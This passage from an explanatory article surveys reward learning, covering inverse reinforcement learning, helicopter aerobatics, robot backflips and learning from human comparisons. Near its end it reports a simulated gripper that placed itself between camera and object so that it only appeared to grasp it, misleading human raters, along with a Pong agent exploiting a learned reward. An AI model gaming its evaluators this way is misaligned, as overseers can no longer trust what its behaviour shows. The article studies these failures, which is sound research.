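The person takes route B eight times as often as route C. Route B's reward must therefore be ln(8), or about 2.08. Route B removes two patches, so the weight on each patch is ln(8)/2, or about 1.04.

The person takes route A exactly as often as route C, so route A's reward must be zero. Its three patches of dirt contribute about 3.12, and the broken vase must cancel this, so the weight on a broken vase is about −3.12.

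A robot that maximises this reward takes route B every time, removing two patches per attempt and never breaking a vase. It earns 2.08 per attempt under the inferred reward, compared with 1.66 for the person. A robot that instead matched the person's feature totals would have copied their accidents.

This is an improvement only if route A was a mistake. Rawat and Rust point out that economists have long used almost the same formula, in models called dynamic discrete choice, but interpret it differently. In those models, people always choose the best option, and their choices only look random because they can see things the researcher cannot. If the vase was already cracked on the days the person took route A, for example, the person was right to take it, and a robot that always takes route B leaves a patch of dirt behind for no reason. The researcher cannot tell from the percentages alone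 which explanation is correct.

They also provide little evidence about whether the model is right. Two weights can reproduce any three nonzero route frequencies, so the model was certain to fit perfectly. A fourth route would test the model. If that route removed one patch and broke nothing, the model predicts that the person would choose it about 2.8 times as often as doing nothing.

The penalty inferred for a vase also depends heavily on rare events. If the person took route A only 1% of the time and route B 89%, a vase would count as about five patches. If they never took route A, no finite weight would fit exactly, because a heavier penalty would always bring the predicted probability of route A closer to zero. Recordings of a very careful cleaner can therefore show that vases matter without showing how much. Ziebart and colleagues used an update rule that tends to keep weights small,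 which should limit this problem, but the final weight would then depend partly on that rule.

### The training loop and its cost

With more routes and features, nobody can solve for the weights by hand. A computer starts with a guess and improves it, looking for the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. The logarithm of a demonstration's probability is w · φ − ln Z. If a weight rises slightly, the first part rises in proportion to the demonstrated total of that feature. The second part, ln Z, rises in proportion to the total that the model predicts. The direction of steepest improvement, or gradient, is therefore:

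gradient = demonstrated feature totals − predicted feature totals

With both weights at zero, the model predicts that the person takes each cleaning route a third of the time, removing 1.67 patches and breaking 0.33 vases on average. The person actually removes 1.9 and breaks 0.1. The gradient is +0.23 for dirt and −0.23 for vases, so the computer raises the dirt weight and lowers the vase weight. Adding the full gradient to the weights raises the predicted dirt total to 1.90, which nearly matches the person's. But predicted breakages also rise, to 0.38, because the model now makes both dirt-removing routes more likely. The next update mostly lowers the vase weight. With enough updates, the weights approach 1.04 and −3.12.

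In a larger problem, each round works as follows:

1. Average the features over all the demonstrations. This only has to happen once.
2. Work backwards from the last time step. For each state, add up the exponentiated rewards of every way of continuing from there. An action's share of this sum is its predicted probability.
3. Work forwards from the starting state, using those probabilities to calculate how often the person would visit each state.
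4. Multiply the visits by the features of each state to get the predicted feature totals.
5. Change each weight in proportion to the gap between the demonstrated and predicted totals, then return to step 2. Stop when the gaps are close to zero.

When the outcome of each action is certain, the search cannot get stuck on a solution that is only locally best. Once the totals match, Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies to a robot that chooses its trajectories with the predicted probabilities.

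Each round takes a lot of computation. With four actions and 50 time steps, there are about 10³⁰ possible sequences of actions. Steps 2 and 3 avoid listing them all, but they still have to cover every state at every time step, and repeat this after each change to the weights. A room with ten objects that could each be in any of 100 places has 10²⁰ arrangements. The computer also needs to know in advance how likely each action is to lead to each state. Rawat and Rust note that this restricts the classic method to problems with few enough states to go through.

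Roads are a convenient case because a car is on only one stretch at a time. Ziebart and colleagues modelled the roads around Pittsburgh with over 300,000 segments and 22 features, covering road type, speed, number of lanes and turns. They had location data from 25 taxi drivers over 12 weeks. Even so, they considered only reasonably good routes to save time.

They trained the model on a fifth of the usable trips and tested it on the other 7,403, giving it the start and end of each. Its most likely route shared 79% of the real route's distance on average, compared with 72% for a model that picked the fastest route. The predicted route covered at least 90% of the real one in only 53% of trips, against 43% for the fastest-route model, so Rawat and Rust overstate the result when they describe it as correctly predicting nearly 80% of paths. The learned weights improved the predictions, though taxi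 drivers often take the fastest road.

### When outcomes are uncertain

A cleaner who squeezes past a vase does not know whether it will fall. Ziebart and colleagues handled such uncertain outcomes with an approximation that works well when chance has little effect on behaviour. When chance has a larger effect, the approximation makes risky actions look too attractive.

Suppose squeezing past the vase breaks it half the time, and a broken vase carries a penalty of 3.12. The average penalty is 1.56. The 2008 formula instead averages the *exponentials* of the two rewards, 0 and −3.12, and takes the logarithm of the result. The outcome where the vase survives dominates that average, so the penalty comes out at only about 0.65. The model treats good luck partly as if the person had chosen it, so it predicts too much risk-taking.

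A later version by Ziebart and others, *maximum causal entropy*, corrects this. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) explains that the entropy of whole trajectories includes randomness in the world as well as in the person's choices. Maximising it therefore favours actions with uncertain outcomes. The causal version counts only the randomness in the person's choices, given what they know when they make each one. In the vase example, it uses the average cost of 1.56. The two versions agree when the outcome of every action is certain.

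### When a feature is missing

All these methods depend on the list of features. If the list leaves out something the person cares about, the computer has to fit a reward function to their behaviour using only the features on the list.

Suppose the designer of the cleaning robot lists dirt as a feature but forgets vases. The best-fitting dirt weight falls from 1.04 to about 0.16, because the person's reluctance to take route A now looks like a weak interest in cleaning. The model still predicts exactly 1.9 patches per attempt, so the feature totals match, but it predicts route A 40% of the time, while the person takes it only 10% of the time. A robot that maximises this reward takes route A every time, because that route removes the most dirt, and so it breaks a vase on every attempt.

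Abbeel and Ng's guarantee no longer covers the vase, because it applies only to rewards built from the listed features. They do show that a small omission causes only a small loss, in proportion to the largest error it causes in any state's reward. This is reassuring if the reward omits a slight preference about which corner to clean first, but much less so if it omits a broken vase.

Checking the individual routes would have revealed the problem here, since the model predicted four times as many trips along route A as the person made. Real data may contain few such clues. Ziebart and colleagues assumed that drivers care about safety, stress and fuel as well as time, but could use only the properties of the roads. They proposed adding the weather and the time of day, which might explain why a driver avoids a steep road in winter or a busy one only at rush hour.

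A designer could give the reward function a separate feature for every state and action. Abbeel and Ng note that these features can represent any reward. But the robot would then learn nothing about a state from demonstrations in similar ones. In Abbeel and Ng's grid experiment, the method needed fewer demonstrations when the researchers specified which features mattered.

### Letting a network find the features

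Researchers then tried to build the list of features automatically. *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) presented a method that constructs its own features, and showed the resulting driving policies on a stretch of highway not used in training.

Later methods replaced the weighted sum entirely with a neural network, which takes in a description or image of the state and outputs a reward. Training still compares demonstrated and predicted behaviour. It adjusts the network's settings to raise the reward of states the person visits more often than predicted and lower the reward of states they visit less often. Gleave and Toyer describe an early system that learned rewards in grid worlds from images.

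This removes the need to choose features but not the need to predict behaviour after every update. Guided Cost Learning, a 2016 method by Finn, Levine and Abbeel, reduced the computation needed for that prediction. As Rawat and Rust explain, it estimates the predicted behaviour from a sample of trajectories instead of going through every state. It also trains the policy only briefly between changes to the reward, and corrects for sampling trajectories from a policy that isn't fully trained. Later adversarial methods train a second network to distinguish the person's behaviour from the robot's, and use its output as a reward.

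The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Its reward model has 360 million parameters and learned travellers' preferences from 110 million trips. They report that it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%.

Networks have their own drawbacks. Training can get stuck at a local optimum, and nobody can work out from 360 million parameters how many patches of dirt a vase is worth. Networks also need a lot of data, which is easy to collect from phones in cars but, as Pyo and colleagues found, slow to record for household chores. A network can only find features that are present in its input, so if the camera never records the underside of the table, the network cannot learn that people mind scratches there.

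## Flips and stunts learned from demonstrations

Unlike driving styles and taxi routes, helicopter stunts are hard to demonstrate, even for an expert pilot, and a bad reward function can wreck the helicopter. From 2006 to 2010, a Stanford group that included Abbeel and Ng used a pilot's demonstrations to teach remote-controlled helicopters, about 1.4 metres long, to fly stunts.

Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006) reported the first four stunts in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*. The helicopter flipped forwards, rolled sideways at low speed, and flew two kinds of "funnel", a steeply tilted sideways circle with either the nose or the tail pointing at the centre.

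The reward function penalised departures from a *target trajectory*, which specifies where the helicopter should be, which way it should face and how fast it should move at each moment. In simplified form:

reward = −(q₁e₁² + q₂e₂² + … + r₁u₁² + r₂u₂² + …)

Each e is the gap between the actual and the target state, each u is the size of a control input, and the weights q and r set how much each one matters. Suppose the helicopter is 2 metres out of place and tilted half a radian (about 29 degrees) too far. If both weights are 1, the position error adds 4 to the penalty and the tilt error only 0.25, so the controller will tilt the helicopter further to get it back into place. The 2006 reward had 24 squared terms, some of which penalised sudden changes in the controls or errors that persisted.

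### A target that no helicopter could fly

For the 2006 flip, the researchers wrote the target by hand. The helicopter was to rotate 360 degrees while staying at a fixed point, which is physically impossible. A rotor pushes only along its own axis, so a helicopter on its side has nothing holding it up and drops. Once upside down, it regains the height by reversing the angle of its blades.

Some error was therefore unavoidable, and the weights determined which errors the controller allowed. *Apprenticeship Learning For Helicopter Control*, a later overview of the project, calls the choice of weights critical in this situation.

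The researchers first tried to infer the weights from a recorded flight, using the method Abbeel and Ng had published in 2004. That method improves its weights over several rounds, and the early weights often produced policies that were unsafe to fly, whereas a bad intermediate policy does no damage in a driving simulator.

The researchers kept the idea but adjusted the reward weights by hand. After each test flight, they found the feature on which the helicopter's flight differed most from the pilot's, and raised or lower its penalty accordingly. For the flip, they spent about an hour choosing weights that let the helicopter flip indefinitely in simulation. The real helicopter oscillated with these weights, which it never did when the pilot flew it, so they increased the penalty for changing the controls quickly. The same weights then worked for the roll.

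### Combining several imperfect flights

A hand-written target failed completely for the tic-toc, a stunt in which the helicopter points its tail at the ground and swings rapidly back and forth like an upside-down pendulum. In *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* (2010), Abbeel, Coates and Ng replaced such targets with ones inferred from the pilot's flights.

The pilot flew each stunt about ten times, and the researchers kept the five or so best attempts. None was perfect. During a flip, for instance, the helicopter tended to drift from its starting point, and a controller that used one such flight as its target would copy the drift. But the pilot made different mistakes each time, so the flights together contained more information about what he intended than any single flight did.

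Averaging the flights doesn't work, because the pilot flew at a slightly different pace each time. If the helicopter is at the top of a 20-metre loop in one recording and still at the bottom in another, the average at that moment is 10 metres above the bottom, which flattens the loop. The averaged path may also be impossible for a helicopter to fly.

Abbeel and colleagues instead treated the intended trajectory as unknown, and each recording as a distorted copy of it:

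recorded state = intended state at the matching moment + slow drift + random error

They also required the intended trajectory to be roughly consistent with a model of how the helicopter moves. Their basic model was inaccurate during violent stunts, with errors in vertical acceleration of up to three times the acceleration due to gravity. If the model made the same error at the same point in every recording, they took this as a fault in the model and corrected it there.

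Neither the intended trajectory nor the matching of moments is known at the start, so the algorithm alternates between them:

1. Assume that each recording runs at an even pace.
2. Estimate the intended trajectory from the matched recordings, along with the typical size of each kind of error.
3. Match each recording to that trajectory again, using *dynamic time warping*, which stretches or compresses time to find the best fit.
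4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

The researchers could also add advice, such as that a good flip stays in one place or that a good loop lies in a vertical plane. They entered these rules as noisy measurements of the intended trajectory, so the inferred flip could still move a little, as a real one must. The inferred loops were rounder than the pilot's, although the researchers had not specified that loops should be round.

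| Part of the system | Flips in 2006 | Stunts learned from several flights |
|---|---|---|
| Target trajectory | Written by hand | Inferred from about five flights, plus advice |
| Terms in the reward | Chosen by people | Chosen by people |
| Weights in the reward | Set by hand, guided by the pilot's flights | Set by hand in the same way |
| Model of the helicopter's movement | Form chosen by people, numbers fitted to flight data | The same, plus fitted corrections for each part of the stunt |

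The algorithm inferred only the target trajectory, not the rest of the reward, although Abbeel and colleagues call this learning a reward function. They themselves note that inverse reinforcement learning extracts a reward function rather than a trajectory. The better target made the weights less important, and a wide range of them worked, probably because a helicopter that can follow its target closely rarely has to trade one error against another.

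### What the helicopters flew

In September 2007, according to Stanford's project page, the helicopter flew its first flips learned from several demonstrations. It flew its first full airshow that November, performing loops, rolls, flips, a tic-toc and other stunts without a pause. The helicopter flew the tic-toc successfully on its first attempt with an inferred target.

In the rolls, the helicopter's position varied by about 2.3 metres (one standard deviation) with the newer controller, compared with 4.6 metres with the 2006 controller. Both the inferred target and a more accurate model of the helicopter contributed to this improvement. Improving the model alone, using data from the computer's own flights, reduced the helicopter's typical distance from its target from 3.29 metres on the first airshow flight to 1.75 metres.

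The helicopter also flew "chaos", often considered the hardest stunt, in which it flips repeatedly while spinning about its rotor axis. The pilot demonstrated only flips on the spot for this stunt. The researchers set the spin themselves, at 320 degrees per second, and redesigned the controller to handle it.

The pilot agreed that the computer flew better than he had in his demonstrations. He had helped build the helicopters, so he was not a neutral judge, but he was an expert comparing the results by eye. The position errors measure only how closely the helicopter followed a target that the researchers' own algorithm produced.

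### Using a second network as the reward

The helicopter method needs an expert who can operate the machine, and a written measure of distance from the target. *Adversarial reward learning* needs neither. It trains two networks against each other:

1. The policy controls a simulated robot and produces some motion.
2. A second network, the *discriminator*, receives short pieces of demonstrated motion and of the robot's motion, and learns to give the demonstrated ones higher scores.
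3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy, with the discriminator's score as the reward.
4. The process repeats, so the discriminator has to pick up subtler differences as the robot improves.

Each round compares the demonstrations with the current policy's behaviour, as in maximum-entropy methods, but here a network called the discriminator makes the comparison. This produces a learned reward that is less reusable than a list of weights, because the discriminator learns to separate the demonstrations from the policy's behaviour at that stage of training.

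Li, Vlastelica and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Agile Skills via Adversarial Imitation of Rough Partial Demonstrations*, describe two earlier versions. Generative adversarial imitation learning, from 2016, compared states and actions, so it needed a record of how an expert worked the controls. Adversarial motion priors, from 2021, didn't need the expert's actions but used the discriminator only for style, so people still had to write a reward for the task itself, such as moving forward.

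### Carrying a robot through a backflip

Li and colleagues wanted the discriminator to define the whole task. Their method, WASABI, taught a backflip to Solo 8, a small four-legged robot with eight motors. To demonstrate the backflip, a person held the robot and moved it through the motion by hand while cameras tracked its body. This would not have been possible with Hopper, the robot that learned a backflip from comparisons in 2017, because Hopper exists only in a simulator. They recorded 20 demonstrations, each 60 frames long.

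The motors were off during the recordings, so the recordings didn't show how the legs should move. Because the robot was carried through the flip by hand, the motion also didn't have to obey the physics of jumping, and the robot may be unable to reproduce it exactly. For each time step, the discriminator received ten numbers about the body: its speed in three directions, its turning speed about three axes, the direction of gravity relative to it (three numbers), and its height.

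**The loss.** A *loss* is the quantity that training makes as small as possible. With the older *least-squares* loss, the discriminator D learns to output +1 for demonstrations and −1 for the robot:

minimise: average of (D(demonstration) − 1)² + average of (D(robot) + 1)²

A further formula turns the discriminator's output into a reward between 0 and 1, and any output of −1 or below earns 0. This makes a backflip hard to learn. The robot's early hops look so unlike the demonstration that the discriminator soon gives about −1 to everything the robot does. A hop that tips slightly backwards then earns almost the same reward as one that doesn't, so the policy gets little guidance.

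WASABI uses the *Wasserstein* loss instead:

minimise: −average of D(demonstration) + average of D(robot)

This pushes one set of scores up and the other down, without fixed targets, so a bad attempt can still score higher than a worse one. The discriminator could keep shrinking the loss by scaling up its outputs, so training must limit how sharply the score can change between similar motions. Under that limit, the gap between the two average scores approximates the "earth mover's distance", the least work needed to reshape one pile of earth into another, with each pile representing one collection of motions. Li and colleagues approximated the limit by penalising large weights in the network and steep changes in the score around the demonstrated motions.

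If the discriminator sees only two steps at a time, the robot may earn a good score by repeating one easy part of the flip, such as the crouch. WASABI can give the discriminator a longer run of steps, and for the simulated backflip it used 16, or about a third of a second. Longer runs tended to help when the demonstrations came from a simulator, but Li and colleagues found no clear gain when a person had carried the robot through the motion by hand. The policy for the real robot's backflip was trained with a discriminator that saw two steps.

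**The other terms.** The full reward is:

w × (imitation reward + crash penalty) + stabilising terms

The imitation reward is the discriminator's score, rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Early in training, the agent mostly receives negative rewards, so it could improve its total by crashing early and ending the attempt. The crash penalty prevents this. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the penalty is −500, which equals the discounted total of receiving −5 at every step forever.

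The stabilising terms penalise abrupt commands, fast joint acceleration, high motor force, and any rolling, turning or sliding to the side. Li and colleagues call these terms task-agnostic, which is mostly accurate because none of them rewards a backflip. But the penalties on sideways movement suit motions that stay in one vertical plane, as all four test motions do, and would work against a sideways roll. The balance between the terms also needed tuning. For the real robot's backflip, the imitation weight w was 0.4 instead of 4, and the penalties on sideways movement were 20 times larger.

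### How good was the backflip?

Li and colleagues used dynamic time warping to measure how far each learned motion was from the hand-carried recordings. This method does not penalise a robot for doing the right thing slightly late. Lower numbers mean a closer match, but numbers are not comparable between motions.

| Motion (simulated) | WASABI | Least-squares loss | Standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
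| Leaping forward | 132 | 155 | 216 |
| Wave-like walk | 247 | 231 | 460 |
| Standing up on the hind legs | 351 | 678 | 494 |
| Backflip | 477 | 814 | 878 |

The older loss worked for the two easier motions and was slightly better than WASABI on the wave. On the backflip, it barely got closer to the demonstrations than a robot that stood still, while WASABI cut the distance by almost half. The loss may not explain the whole difference, because the search for good settings chose a 16-step input for WASABI and a two-step input for the older loss. On the real Solo 8, the backflip's distance was 504, close to the simulated result, which is good evidence that a crude demonstration can teach a real robot to flip.

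A distance of 477 is hard to interpret on its own, because nobody knows how close a perfect backflip by Solo 8 would come to those recordings. Li and colleagues therefore ran a second test with a hand-written score, which the robot receives on landing in proportion to the angle it turned in the air. They trained an expert policy directly on this score, recorded 1,000 of its simulated trajectories, and had WASABI learn from those.

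| Policy | Backflip score |
|---|---|
| Expert trained on the score | 0.77 |
| WASABI, shown only the body's motion | 0.36 |
| WASABI, shown the body and the joints | 0.28 |
| Least-squares loss, shown only the body's motion | 0.12 |
| Least-squares loss, shown the body and the joints | 0.06 |

WASABI's policies reached about 70% to 75% of the expert's score for standing up, but only 36% to 47% for the backflip. Li and colleagues describe the policies as performing "comparably" to the experts, which is reasonable for standing up but too generous for the backflip. An exact copy of the expert would have scored 0.77, and the policies fell well short of that even though these demonstrations were physically possible and far more numerous than the hand-carried ones. The test supports the weaker claim that WASABI's learned reward pushes the robot towards backflips much more effectively than the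 older loss does.

The second test also didn't use the hand-carried demonstrations, so it provides little evidence about them. Like OpenAI's formula for Hopper, the score depends on turning and not on how the flip looks. Neither test had people judge whether the backflip was good.

### Flips in 2026: tracking a reference motion

Recent robots have performed harder acrobatics, often with a simpler approach called *motion tracking*. Researchers take a reference motion and write a reward for staying close to it. Like the helicopter controller, this approach doesn't infer a reward function.

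In *Flip Stunts on Bicycle Robots using Iterative Motion Imitation*, Kim, Fahmi and colleagues (2026) taught a front flip to a robot the size of a child's bicycle, with a heavy jointed body in place of a rider. The first reference motion came from a hand-built controller, not a human demonstration. The controller drove a simulated robot off a table, which gave it extra time to turn. The motion was unsafe because the robot's parts collided with each other, and the robot needed a separate controller to land.

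The researchers trained a policy to track this reference from flat ground while obeying limits on joint positions. They then recorded its motion and used the recording as the reference for the next policy, which also had to obey limits on motor force and landing speed. Each round replaced part of an impossible motion with something the robot could do.

The written reward gives up to 20 points per step for matching the reference's orientation, 4 for its position and 1 for its joint angles. Errors below a set tolerance don't reduce the score, so the robot can get full points without copying the reference exactly. Other terms penalise jerky commands and hard contact, and reward balancing quietly after the landing.

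In simulation, a policy trained on the refined reference succeeded in 93% of attempts, compared with 49% for one trained on the original. Success meant finishing the attempt without breaking a limit or straying too far from the reference, which is harder when the reference is impossible. The refined reference also benefited from an earlier round of training. The difference was clearer on a harder task, a flip onto a 70-centimetre box, where the success rate was 92% with the refined reference and zero with the original. The flat-ground flip also worked on real robots, with about 0.8 seconds in the air.

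Humanoid robots learn flips in much the same way. *UniLab* (2026), a system for training robots in simulation, includes a flip and a flip off a wall for a humanoid with 29 joints. Each tracking term in its reward has the form exp(−e²/σ²), where e is the gap between the robot and a reference clip and σ sets how strict the term is. A perfect match scores 1, a gap of σ scores 0.37, and a gap of 3σ scores almost nothing. The flip, the wall flip and a climb use the same set of terms, and the clip determines which stunt the robot learns. People still adjust the weights, for example by adding terms for the limbs for the climb.

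Other projects reuse existing trackers. *KungfuAthleteBot* (2026), which learns fast athletic movements from video, takes its tracking reward from an earlier system, BeyondMimic, and also has separate terms for recovery. *UniAct* (2025) adapts the same system to follow hours of varied motion. With a general tracking reward, researchers can teach a new stunt by supplying a new clip, without working out what makes the stunt good.

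### What a demonstration of a flip leaves out

A demonstration shows details that are awkward to write down, such as the order and rough speed of the movements and the direction of the turn, which GPT-4's back-flip program for Hopper did not specify. If it records only the body's motion, it can also be used for more than one robot. Li and colleagues reused the Solo 8 recordings for ANYmal, a larger four-legged robot, by adding 0.25 metres to the height, and ANYmal learned both the wave and the backflip.

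The recordings didn't show the Solo 8 robot when to stop, so the learned reward still favored another flip after the first. To get a single flip, Li and colleagues had to give the policy a signal when it had completed one, hold the imitation reward constant from then on, and write another reward term for standing still.

A demonstration can also contain choices that suit the demonstrator but not the robot. When the helicopter pilot landed without engine power, he came in fast because he could judge the height well enough to time the final manoeuvre. The computer was worse at sensing height but better at sensing rotor speed, so a slower approach was safer for it. Abbeel and colleagues slowed down the pilot's best landing before using it as a target, and the helicopter then landed 25 times without damage.

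Closeness to a demonstration is a poor measure of quality, especially when the demonstration is rough. A person demonstrating a flip can hold the Solo 8 robot upside down for as long as they like, but the robot can't hover there during a real flip. It has to depart from the recording to flip well, and this worsens its score on the distance measure. A tracking reward has the same weakness, because a flip that is higher and cleaner than the reference can earn less than a faithful copy.

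In the bicycle project, an operator watches the simulated flip and decides whether it is good enough or needs another round. Kim and colleagues regard this reliance on human judgement as a limitation and suggest training on the operator's preferences directly.

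## Learning a reward from comparisons when nobody can demonstrate the task

Nobody can easily demonstrate a backflip with Hopper's body, so Christiano and colleagues needed a method that relied only on people's judgement. It also had to work with untrained users and take little of their time.

A person acting as the reward function would have to score everything the robot does, which would take far too long. OpenAI reports that Hopper went through about 70 hours of simulated experience while learning the backflip, and someone would have had to watch all of it. Christiano and colleagues trained a reward model to predict what the person would prefer. The person judged a small sample of the robot's behaviour, and the reward model scored the rest. Earlier researchers had also learned rewards from comparisons, but mostly on small problems with hand-written features.

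### Acting, asking and fitting

The method runs three processes at the same time:

1. *Acting.* The policy controls the robot, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to collect as much reward as possible from the current reward model.
2. *Asking.* The software cuts pairs of short clips from the robot's behaviour and shows them to a person, who picks the better one.
3. *Fitting.* Training adjusts the reward model to agree with the person's answers so far.

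The reward therefore keeps changing while the policy learns from it, so the researchers chose reinforcement learning algorithms that tolerate a moving target.

The person can also call a pair a tie. If they answer "can't tell", the software discards the pair. For the simulated robots, a quarter of the questions came at the beginning, when the movements were random. Questions then became less frequent but continued throughout training, so that the reward model could stay accurate as the robots' behaviour changed.

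A person can compare two clips even when the robot is moving at random. If Hopper tips backwards in one clip and falls on its face in the other, the person can choose the first as closer to a backflip, and that choice already helps train the reward. By contrast, the older discriminator loss in the Solo 8 experiments gave nearly every early attempt the same low score.

### Turning choices into rewards

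The reward model gives a number to each moment, but the person only chooses between whole clips. The *Bradley-Terry model*, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects the two. If R(A) is the sum of the predicted rewards over clip A, and R(B) is the sum over clip B, then:

P(person prefers A) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

This is the Boltzmann-rational formula with only two options. Its denominator has two terms instead of one for every possible trajectory, so fitting the reward is an ordinary classification problem and doesn't require a model of how the environment works.

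If the rewards in clip A add up to 2 and those in clip B add up to 1, the predicted probability that the person prefers A is e²/(e² + e¹), or about 0.73. Sums of 102 and 101 would give the same probability, because only the difference matters. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Comparisons of equally long clips can't determine where zero lies on the reward scale, so the researchers shifted the rewards to an average of zero before training the policy on them.

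The reward model's loss is:

loss = −Σ [m ln P + (1 − m) ln(1 − P)]

The sum runs over all the comparisons. P is the predicted probability that the person prefers A, and m records the answer: 1 for A, 0 for B and 0.5 for a tie. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if they pick B, so an unexpected answer changes the reward model more. A single answer doesn't show which moment made a clip better. But if the person keeps preferring clips with backward rotation, training can reduce the loss by raising the predicted reward for those moments.

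People sometimes press the wrong button even when the choice is obvious. The researchers therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. A follow-up on video games, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), gives the adjusted probability as 0.9P + 0.05. This lowers the 0.73 in the example to 0.71.

The adjustment matters much more when the clips are very different. If the sums are 10 and 0 and the person picks the worse clip by accident, the plain formula gives a loss of about 10, and training pushes hard to close the gap. With the adjustment, the loss is about 3 and training barely changes the gap. The assumed rate is realistic, or slightly low. If 10% of answers are random, half of those will be right by luck, so 5% of all answers will be wrong. Ibarz and colleagues measured error rates of 5% to 10% among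 their human raters.

The formula also assumes that people judge a clip only by what happens in it. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, argue that people also consider what is likely to happen next and what could have happened instead. For example, a clip may end with Hopper in mid-air, turning well but about to land on its head. A rater who foresees the crash may reject the clip, and the reward model would then penalise the good rotation. Christiano and colleagues told their paid raters to judge only what they saw in the clip, which should reduce this problem but probably doesn't remove it.

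### Choosing which clips to compare

To use people's time well, the software tries to ask about pairs for which the reward model's predictions are uncertain. It trains an *ensemble* of three reward models, each on a different random sample of the comparisons, and averages their rescaled rewards. It then draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs and keeps those for which the three models' predictions differ most. If the models put the probability that clip A is better at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the pair is worth asking about. If all three put it at 0.5, they all rate the clips as about equally good, and the software will probably skip the pair.

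The evidence for selecting which pairs to show people, rather than choosing them at random, is mixed. Christiano and colleagues call their selection method a crude approximation and found that it made the results worse on some tasks. Ibarz and colleagues got no benefit from selecting pairs and went back to random ones. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) found that selection helped a four-legged robot learn to walk but made no difference on two simpler tasks. The success of learning from comparisons doesn't seem to depend on selecting pairs carefully.

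### What the backflip showed

The Hopper robot learned to backflip consistently from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to answer. Each comparison showed two 1.5-second clips, so together they covered 45 minutes of footage, or about 1% of the robot's 70 hours of experience.

The researchers gave the feedback themselves and judged the result by eye. The published video leaves little doubt that the robot can do a backflip. But the researchers did not report how often training succeeds, have anyone outside the team rate the flips, or test whether someone who knew nothing about the method could have taught the flip.

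With 800 comparisons, the same procedure taught a simulated two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah to move forward on one leg. In the racing game Enduro, a car learned from about 1,300 comparisons to stay level with other cars instead of passing them, though changes in the background confused it. The game's own score rewards overtaking, so this behaviour must have come from the comparisons.

Lee and colleagues later taught Hopper a backflip with only 50 comparisons. Before asking for any comparisons, their system rewarded the robot for exploring unfamiliar states, so the first clips showed more varied movement. It also recalculated the rewards for all of the robot's past experience whenever the reward model changed, which let the policy keep learning from old attempts. The researchers again made the comparisons themselves, and they did not report a measure of whether this backflip was as good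 as the one from 2017.

### Tests against a known reward

To measure how well the method worked, Christiano and colleagues also used tasks that already had a written reward. They hid this reward from the learner and used it to score the final behaviour. In some runs, paid contractors chose between the clips, and in others a program did, always choosing the clip with the higher true reward.

On eight simulated robot tasks, such as running or balancing a pole, learning from 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward, though results varied more between runs. With 1,400 answers from the program, the learned reward worked slightly better than the true one. The researchers suggest that the learned reward also rewarded the steps that usually lead to success, which made the task easier to learn. On most tasks, human answers were between half as useful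 and just as useful as the program's. On one task, human answers worked much better than the program's because people had been told to prefer a robot that stood upright.

These results are weaker evidence about subjective tasks than they appear. For Hopper, the contractors were told to prefer the clip in which the robot moved further right, and to break ties by height, which nearly states the reward in words. The tests show that a network can recover a fairly simple rule from choices between clips, but they leave open whether it can recover a standard that nobody can put into words.

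Seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human comparisons per game. With answers from the program, the method matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong. It eventually came close on Seaquest and Q\*bert, but not on Space Invaders or Breakout. With human answers, it failed to complete the first level of Q\*bert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), in *Learning through human feedback*, say the method "failed to work at all" on games like Q\*bert and Breakout. This seems too harsh for Breakout, where the method learned to score about 20 points.

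In Enduro, however, the policy trained on human feedback outperformed the one trained on the game's score. A player that acts at random rarely passes another car, so the score provided little signal for ordinary reinforcement learning. The human raters rewarded any progress towards passing a car.

On the robot tasks, a reward model trained on comparisons did much better than one trained on the total reward of each clip, even though those totals were exact. This was probably because the totals varied so much in size. On Atari, neither type of feedback was consistently better.

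### Endless rallies in Pong

When the researchers asked all their questions at the start of training, the Pong player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them. It returned the ball the same way over and over, in rallies that could go on indefinitely.

The problem was that the answers covered only early behaviour. Rater error was not the cause, because a program that knew the true score gave every answer in this test. An untrained player misses most balls, so the early clips probably showed many lost points and few winning shots. Leike and colleagues explain in their 2017 article that the reward model then has to predict the reward in situations where it has had no feedback. If the prediction is too high, the policy learns to seek out those situations.

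A clip of an endless rally also looks like competent play on its own, because at under two seconds it is too short to show that the rally will never end. It looks worse only beside a clip of the machine winning a point, and someone has to make that comparison after the machine has learned to rally. Asking people for comparisons throughout training makes this possible.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this kind of failure more systematically in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. A learned reward may depend on something that merely tended to accompany good behaviour in the clips. A policy trained on that reward then ends up in unfamiliar situations where the predicted reward is high but the true reward is low. They found that irrelevant features, mistaken answers and an incomplete view of the situation can all make the problem worse.

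### A gripper that only appeared to hold an object

Asking more questions doesn't help if the rater can't see what happened. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The raters couldn't judge depth from a flat image. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made distances easier to see.

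Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed this problem mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They assume the person forms a belief about what happened from what is visible, and chooses between clips according to that belief. Under this assumption, standard reward learning finds a reward for how good the behaviour *looks*.

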